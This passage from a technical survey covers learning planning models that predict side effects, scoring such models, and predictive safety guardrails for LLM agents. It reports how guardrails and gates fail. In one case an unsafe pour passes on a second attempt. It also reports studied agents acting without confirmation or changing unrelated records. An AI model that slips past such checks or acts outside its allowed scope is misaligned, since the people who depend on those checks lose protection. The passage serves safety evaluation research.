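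Images show the vase regardless of what the actions require, but they add another source of error. *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) separates uncertainty about what actions do from uncertainty about which facts an image shows. If the vase looks different after a crossing, the crossing may have damaged it, or the program may have misread one of the images. When a learner invents its own symbols from images, someone has to find out which symbol means "broken" before a planner can give it a weight.

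### Effects that come later or concern other agents

A robot bumps a vase while crossing the hall, and the vase falls later, while the robot is waiting at the door. The recording shows the vase intact after the crossing and broken after the wait, so SAM learns that waiting breaks vases and crossing doesn't. If the recording stops when the parcel arrives, it may not include the breakage. EPI-SAM's method of reasoning about two possible causes is the closest remedy in this literature, but it handles immediate changes that weren't observed. If sensors show the vase intact after the crossing, EPI-SAM also attributes the breakage to the wait.

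An extra fluent can express a delayed effect. If the vocabulary includes "vase wobbling", the model can represent crossing as making the vase wobble, and give every later action the conditional effect of breaking a wobbling vase. The learner then needs to support conditional effects, and it needs recordings that continue after the plan ends and a sensor that detects wobbling. A longer delay requires more fluents or a clock.

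Effects on other agents' knowledge are harder to record. If a robot moves a key from a drawer to a shelf, a STRIPS model can describe the key's new position, but the owner still believes it is in the drawer. *Dynamic epistemic logic* describes actions by how they change what each agent knows, and *Learning to Act and Observe in Partially Observable Domains* mentions earlier algorithms that learn deterministic actions in this form. A household log doesn't contain people's beliefs, so the learner would have to ask people what they believe or infer it from what each person could see.

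It is better to leave what other agents can do out of an action's effects. In the wildlife example, "the beaver cannot reach the tree" becomes true when oil blocks the last open route. If there are ten separate routes, blocking one has this effect only when the other nine are already blocked, and a condition that long is far beyond what Conditional-SAM can learn. It is easier to learn how trucks spread oil and how beavers move, including from beavers' failed attempts to enter oily cells, and have the planner compute whether the beaver can reach the tree.

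### What a learning procedure needs

Each requirement in this table addresses a failure described above.

| Task | Requirement | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Objects near the action, even if it doesn't name them | The log of a crossing contains no vase |
| Record | Each important fact both before and after the action | The learner cannot tell whether the vase survived |
| Record | How often each outcome occurs | A 1% breakage passes for sensor noise |
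| Record | The states for some time after the plan ends | The vase falls when nobody is recording |
| Record | Other agents' successful and failed actions, and what those agents could see | The planner cannot work out whom the oil blocks or whom the moved key misleads |
| Represent | Fluents for damage, even if no action depends on them | Action sequences are the same with and without breakage |
| Represent | Effects on every object that meets a condition | The model predicts that the second vase survives |
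| Represent | Conditions, including numeric thresholds | The model predicts a breakage at every speed |
| Represent | Probabilities | More data strengthens the wrong hypothesis |
| Represent | Intermediate facts, such as a wobbling vase | The model blames waiting for the breakage |
| Explore | The same action under different conditions | "Carrying" and "lights on" remain indistinguishable |
| Explore | Rare combinations, such as a car on a road that the agent destroys | The effect never occurs in the data |
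| Explore | Objects outside the parameters, before one of them changes | No hypothesis prompts a test until the first vase breaks |
| Explore | In a simulator, with replaceable objects or under supervision | The search for damage causes it, or ends in a dead end |

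## Testing whether a learned model predicts side effects

A learner can meet every requirement in that table and still return a model that misses side effects, so the model itself needs testing. The usual tests check whether plans will reach their goals, and a model can score perfectly on most of them without predicting any damage.

### Three kinds of score

Stern, Lamanna and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Planning Model-Learning Algorithms*, sort the tests into comparison with a reference model, predictive power, and problem-solving ability.

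The comparison needs a handwritten reference model that is treated as correct. An action's *precision* is the share of its learned effects that are also in the reference, and its *recall* is the share of the reference's effects that the learner found. Suppose the reference lists five effects for crossing the hall: two for the robot's change of position and three for the damage. A model that omits only the broken vase has a recall of 4/5, and so does a model that omits only the robot's arrival, although the second would be useless for planning a delivery. The choice of reference matters even more. If its author was thinking only of deliveries and listed just the two position effects, a learned model that correctly includes all five effects has a precision of 2/5, while a model with only the position effects has perfect precision and recall.

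*Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (2026) reports only the share of reference preconditions and effects that its generated models recover. This score doesn't change when a model includes true effects that are missing from the reference.

Tests of predictive power need no reference model, only an environment in which the tester can try actions. Let s be a test state, ŝ the next state according to the model, and s′ the real next state, each written as a full set of literals. The test counts

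$$\mathrm{TP} = |(\hat s \setminus s) \cap (s' \setminus s)|, \quad \mathrm{FP} = |(\hat s \setminus s) \setminus s'|, \quad \mathrm{FN} = |(\hat s \cap s) \setminus s'|.$$

True positives (TP) are predicted changes that happened, false positives (FP) are predicted changes that didn't, and false negatives (FN) are literals that the model expected to stay true but that became false. Precision is TP/(TP + FP) and recall is TP/(TP + FN). If an action breaks a vase and the model predicts no change, the literal "vase not broken" adds 1 to FN.

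A test state can expose this omission only if the vase is still intact. The model must also permit the action in that state, or it predicts no next state to compare. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* points out that a safe learner such as Conditional-SAM therefore always has perfect effect scores. In TPP, one of Stern and colleagues' test domains, SAM had an effect recall of 1.00. But averaged over the actions, its model permitted an action in only 27% of the states where it was possible, and the planner solved none of the problems.

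Problem-solving tests run a planner on the learned model and try out the plans. They are still the main measure in *Automating Domain Model Generation*, which uses ten problems per domain. Stern and colleagues also count *false plans*, which are valid under the learned model but fail in the environment. In their results for a domain called Goldminer, a learner called OffLAM scored 1.00 for precision and recall in predicting both effects and when actions are possible, yet every plan made with its model failed. The model lacked one delete effect that had never shown up in the training recordings, and later actions in the plans depended on it. The test states came from recordings made in the same way, so they apparently didn't show the effect either. SAM learned from the same recordings but kept the unseen effect as a precondition, and its model solved every problem.

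OffLAM's error showed up only in the failed plans. If the missing effect had been one that no later action depends on, such as a broken vase, the plans would have succeeded and OffLAM would have had a perfect score for problem solving too.

### Accuracy and recall for rare damage

Suppose a tester has 1,000 recorded transitions, 20 of which have a side effect, and uses two models to predict which ones do. The first model never predicts a side effect. The second correctly predicts 15 of the 20 and raises 40 false alarms.

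| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never predicts a side effect | 98% | undefined | 0% |
| Finds 15, with 40 false alarms | 95.5% | 27% | 75% |

Only the less accurate model could help a planner avoid damage. The first model's precision is undefined because it is 0/0, and some software has to assign it a value. AMLGym, the package that computes Stern and colleagues' measures, sets precision to 1 when a model predicts no changes for an action, so precision alone doesn't reveal the first model's flaw either.

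A larger vocabulary makes accuracy look even better. With 200 fluents, the 1,000 transitions contain 200,000 facts to predict. If each side effect changes one fluent and the model misses all 20, it still predicts 99.99% of the facts correctly.

Ordinary effect recall usefully ignores facts that stay the same, but it counts side effects together with the changes that the task needs. Suppose 1,000 transitions contain 20 side effects in total, and each transition also includes three routine changes, such as those to the robot's old and new positions. A model that predicts every routine change and none of the side effects then has a recall of 3,000/3,020, or 99.3%. The tester would have to calculate recall separately for changes that neither the goal nor any later action in the plan requires. Kumar and colleagues' backward pass already identifies the necessary changes, so a program could use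 it to exclude them.

Twenty cases is also a small sample. A model that found all 20 could still miss up to about 14% of side effects in general, because a model with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance (0.86<sup>20</sup>) of finding all 20. To bring that limit down to 1%, the tester would need about 300 transitions with side effects, or 15,000 transitions in total at the same rate.

The source of the transitions matters as much as their number. Stern and colleagues generate test data with a simulated agent that follows plans from the reference model and takes a random action 20% of the time. If a random action makes the goal unreachable, the program goes back and picks another. Replacing these actions is sensible for testing problem solving, but it removes some of the irreversible mistakes that would be most useful for testing side effects.

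Stern and colleagues also warn that a planner can favor states where the model is wrong, if the errors make goals easier to reach. The same can happen when the errors make plans appear to have fewer side effects. A tester should therefore let the side-effect planner choose plans with the learned model, run them in a simulator, and compare the predicted number of side effects with the actual number. For the model that omits the hall's damage, the predicted number would be 0 and the actual number 3.

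### The call for side-effect benchmarks

In their 2022 position paper, Klassen and colleagues proposed developing safety benchmarks for symbolic planning, as others had done for reinforcement learning with *AI Safety Gridworlds* in 2017. Their talk slides also suggest a competition. The group had already published the code for its own side-effect planner, including the wildlife domain and the three adapted competition domains. These problems have side effects to avoid, but they test the planner rather than a learner, because the planner is given a correct handwritten model.

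Stern and colleagues' benchmark, which came three years later, does test learners, on 20 domains from the International Planning Competition, but none of its measures separates side effects from the changes the goal requires. Combining the benchmark with the earlier work looks feasible. One could record trucks and beavers in the wildlife domain, give the recordings to a learner, plan with the learned model, and count the blocked goals in the real domain. The goals would have to omit something that matters, and some recordings would have to start before the damage was done.

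Benchmarks for software agents are closer to what Klassen and colleagues asked for. AppWorld, which Kovalenko and Redchych describe, has agents write code for nine simulated applications and checks the final database for unintended changes. Their own test environment, EffectWorld, replays an agent's calls from a fresh state and marks the task as failed if anything outside the goal has changed. This check applies nearly the 2022 definition of a fluent side effect to the real final state. Before any extra training, the small model Qwen3-4B changed unrelated items in 10% of 498 office tasks. Both AppWorld and EffectWorld test what an agent did, without requiring it to predict anything.

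### Guardrails that predict consequences

Some recent systems make predictions for such agents. A *guardrail* is a program that checks an agent's actions before the agent takes them, and a predictive guardrail uses a world model to predict what an action might cause.

*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictive guardrail for agents that operate computers. In the paper's example, an agent setting up a programming project changes the version of Python that the operating system relies on. The project now runs, but package managers and other important services break, and the repair may involve reinstalling the system. A guardrail that judges only the current step would probably approve the change as a harmless upgrade.

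SafePred gives a language model the current screen, the proposed action, the task, the recent steps, the plan and a list of safety rules. The language model describes in words what will change on the screen and how the action will affect the rest of the task. It also names the rules the action would violate. A fixed function converts the violations into a risk score, and the agent may choose only among actions that score below a threshold. If no action qualifies, the agent receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes something else.

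SafePred scored above 97.6% for safety on two benchmarks. On one of them, WASP, it also improved task performance by up to 21.4% over guardrails that judge only the current step. But the risks in WASP are all malicious instructions planted in web content, which Chen and colleagues class as short-term, so success there is not evidence about delayed damage. The scores also measure the agent and the guardrail together, so they don't show whether the predictions were right or whether the agent used them well.

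### What changed when agents received predictions

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, examined those two questions separately. They used two simulated environments. HarnessAudit contains digital workflows with limits on which tools, records and information an agent may use, and IS-Bench contains household tasks with physical hazards. Four language models acted as agents in three settings:

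- **No prediction:** the agent acts on its own reasoning.
- **Advisory:** the agent may consult a world model about an action and may ignore the answer.
- **Binding:** a gate checks proposed actions and sends back those that the world model considers too risky.

By default, the same language model served as both agent and world model. Each cell in the table gives the results for no prediction, advisory prediction and binding prediction, in that order. The first two columns show scores out of 100 on the digital tasks, and the last shows the percentage of household runs that completed the task and passed the safety checks.

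| Agent | Safety adherence | Task completion | Safe household success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.81, 73.40, 85.10 | 83.63, 84.42, 82.41 | 22.98, 24.22, 22.36 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.51, 70.12, 72.20 | 88.07, 88.21, 88.16 | 20.38, 20.00, 32.98 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.41, 62.54, 74.50 | 85.69, 84.22, 77.26 | 28.29, 28.86, 21.15 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.51, 75.12, 78.29 | 89.81, 83.31, 85.15 | 27.50, 22.00, 26.00 |

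Advisory predictions lowered safety adherence by 3.41 points for Qwen and 1.87 for GLM, and raised it by 2.61 for GPT-5.6-Terra. The smaller differences may be chance. Qwen was also tested with two other models as predictors, and its three scores without predictions ranged from 76.81 to 78.79, although nothing relevant differed between those runs. Qwen's decline is more convincing because advice from the other two predictors also lowered its adherence, by 4.78 and 5.90 points. In the household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted the world model, so predictions can't explain why its safe successes fell from 27.5% to 22%.

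Binding predictions raised safety adherence for all four agents on the digital tasks. GPT-5.6-Terra's safety adherence rose by 5.78 points, but its task completion fell by 4.66. On the household tasks, only Gemini had more safe successes with the gate than without predictions. The gate also increased the average number of tokens, the units of text that a model processes, to 6.3 times the original number on digital tasks and 3.2 times on household tasks.

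#### Good accuracy, weak recall

To test the predictions themselves, Zhao and colleagues gave seven models recordings of past runs. Each model received the history up to some point and the next proposed action, and had to predict whether that action, or one a few steps later, would be risky. Predictions extended up to the sixth action in the digital recordings and up to the third in the household ones.

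Accuracy was often fairly high even when the models missed many of the risky actions, because most actions are harmless, as in the 98% example. Zhao and colleagues plot recall as curves without printing the values, but the curves show that for several models, recall fell markedly after the first action while accuracy stayed about the same. Qwen-AgentWorld's recall stayed comparatively stable when it judged later steps directly, and some curves for the household tasks recovered.

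Choosing the more accurate predictor could therefore mean choosing the worse one. When Qwen3.5-27B was given the full safety rules and predicted the sixth action, simulating the intermediate steps gave higher accuracy but lower recall than judging that action directly.

These long-range results probably understate how accurate the models would be when used for planning. The models had to predict both the agent's later actions and the effects of those actions. In planning, the plan already specifies the later actions, so the model only has to predict their effects.

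#### Unrelated explanations and real outcomes

Zhao and colleagues also changed the content of the predictions before the agent and the gate received them. With Qwen as the agent, they replaced the gate's explanations with unrelated text. Safety adherence rose from 85.10 to 88.56, and task completion fell from 82.41 to 71.92. They take this as evidence that safety can improve without faithful use of the predictions. The evidence is weaker than it sounds because the agent lost only the explanations. The gate still had the original verdict on each action and could block the risky ones.

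Another variant also reversed the verdicts, so that the gate blocked actions predicted to be safe and allowed those predicted to be risky. Safety adherence was 90.13 for Qwen and 100 for Gemini, while task completion was 13.67 and 4.70. An agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. SAM's perfect effect recall in TPP has a similar explanation, and both scores are misleading unless reported with the number of completed tasks.

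A further variant replaced predictions with real outcomes. A program carried out each proposed action in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the environment, and checked the result against the available safety rules. Compared with ordinary binding predictions, this raised safety adherence from 72.20 to 82.38 for Gemini, but adherence fell slightly for Qwen (85.10 to 84.71) and GLM (74.50 to 73.77). All three models still committed violations. The sandbox tests one action at a time, and later decisions can undo the benefit of a correct warning.

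In one household run, a warning failed to prevent an unsafe action. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action, and the world model's output recommended switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulator has no way to switch off the strip, so in planning terms the recommended action's preconditions could never be true. When the agent proposed pouring again, the world model estimated the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, although the strip was still live. The gate let the action through, and the run failed the safety check.

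An earlier study also suggests that accurate predictions are not enough. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents test actions in an exact copy of their environment. Some agents used the copy in fewer than 1% of cases, and most models outside the GPT-5 family did worse on average with it than without it. These agents had to decide when to simulate and then interpret the result. A planner that minimizes predicted side effects does neither, because it scores each plan from the predictions, so better predictions should help it more directly.

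### Tool labels as a very small action model

Kovalenko and Redchych's tool labels, from October 2026, don't require a language model to predict anything. The labels are "pure", "read", "write" (for changes that can be corrected) and "destructive" (for irreversible changes). A further mark records whether repeating a call changes anything. A tool's *footprint* is the set of resources it reads and writes.

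A declared footprint is an action model with most of the detail removed. Like a list of possible effects, it limits which facts a call may change but doesn't give their new values. It also brings back the frame assumption, because the checker treats everything outside the footprint as unchanged by the call. If the declaration's author forgets that moving a meeting also emails the guests, rules based on the footprint will miss the emails.

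The checker's confirmation rule works for any labelled tool, but getting a model to follow it on unfamiliar tools was harder. After training on office tools, Qwen3-4B nearly always behaved correctly with them. In 547 shopping tasks with tools it had never seen, however, it paid, cancelled or refunded without confirmation 24 times, compared with 7 times before the training. It had apparently learned to associate asking for confirmation with the names of the office tools. A version trained with the labels in the tool descriptions and some of the tools renamed still acted without confirmation 19 times, and the improvement was not statistically significant.

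The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets developers give similar hints by marking a tool as read-only or destructive, but the marks are advisory. Kovalenko and Redchych cite a census of 98,291 tools which found that such marks are widespread but too coarse to show what a call does.

### From broken rules to changed fluents

Zhao and colleagues tested predictors that return a verdict, the rules that an action would break, and an explanation. The predictors don't list the fluents that an action would change, so a planner could not use their answers to count side effects. For example, two actions might each break one rule even though one changes a single record and the other changes thirty.

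A vase that no rule mentions is also missing from the answers. Whoever writes the rules has to think of it in advance, just as whoever writes a goal does. Zhao and colleagues' household results suggest that a lot depends on this, since recall was especially weak when the models received only general safety advice, or rules extracted from other tasks, instead of the rules for the task at hand.

SafePred may offer a way around this, because its world model describes the next screen before it evaluates the action. A tester could compare that description with the real next screen and calculate what share of the changes it included. This would measure recall for changes rather than violations, and it would cover changes that no rule mentions, if they are visible on the screen.
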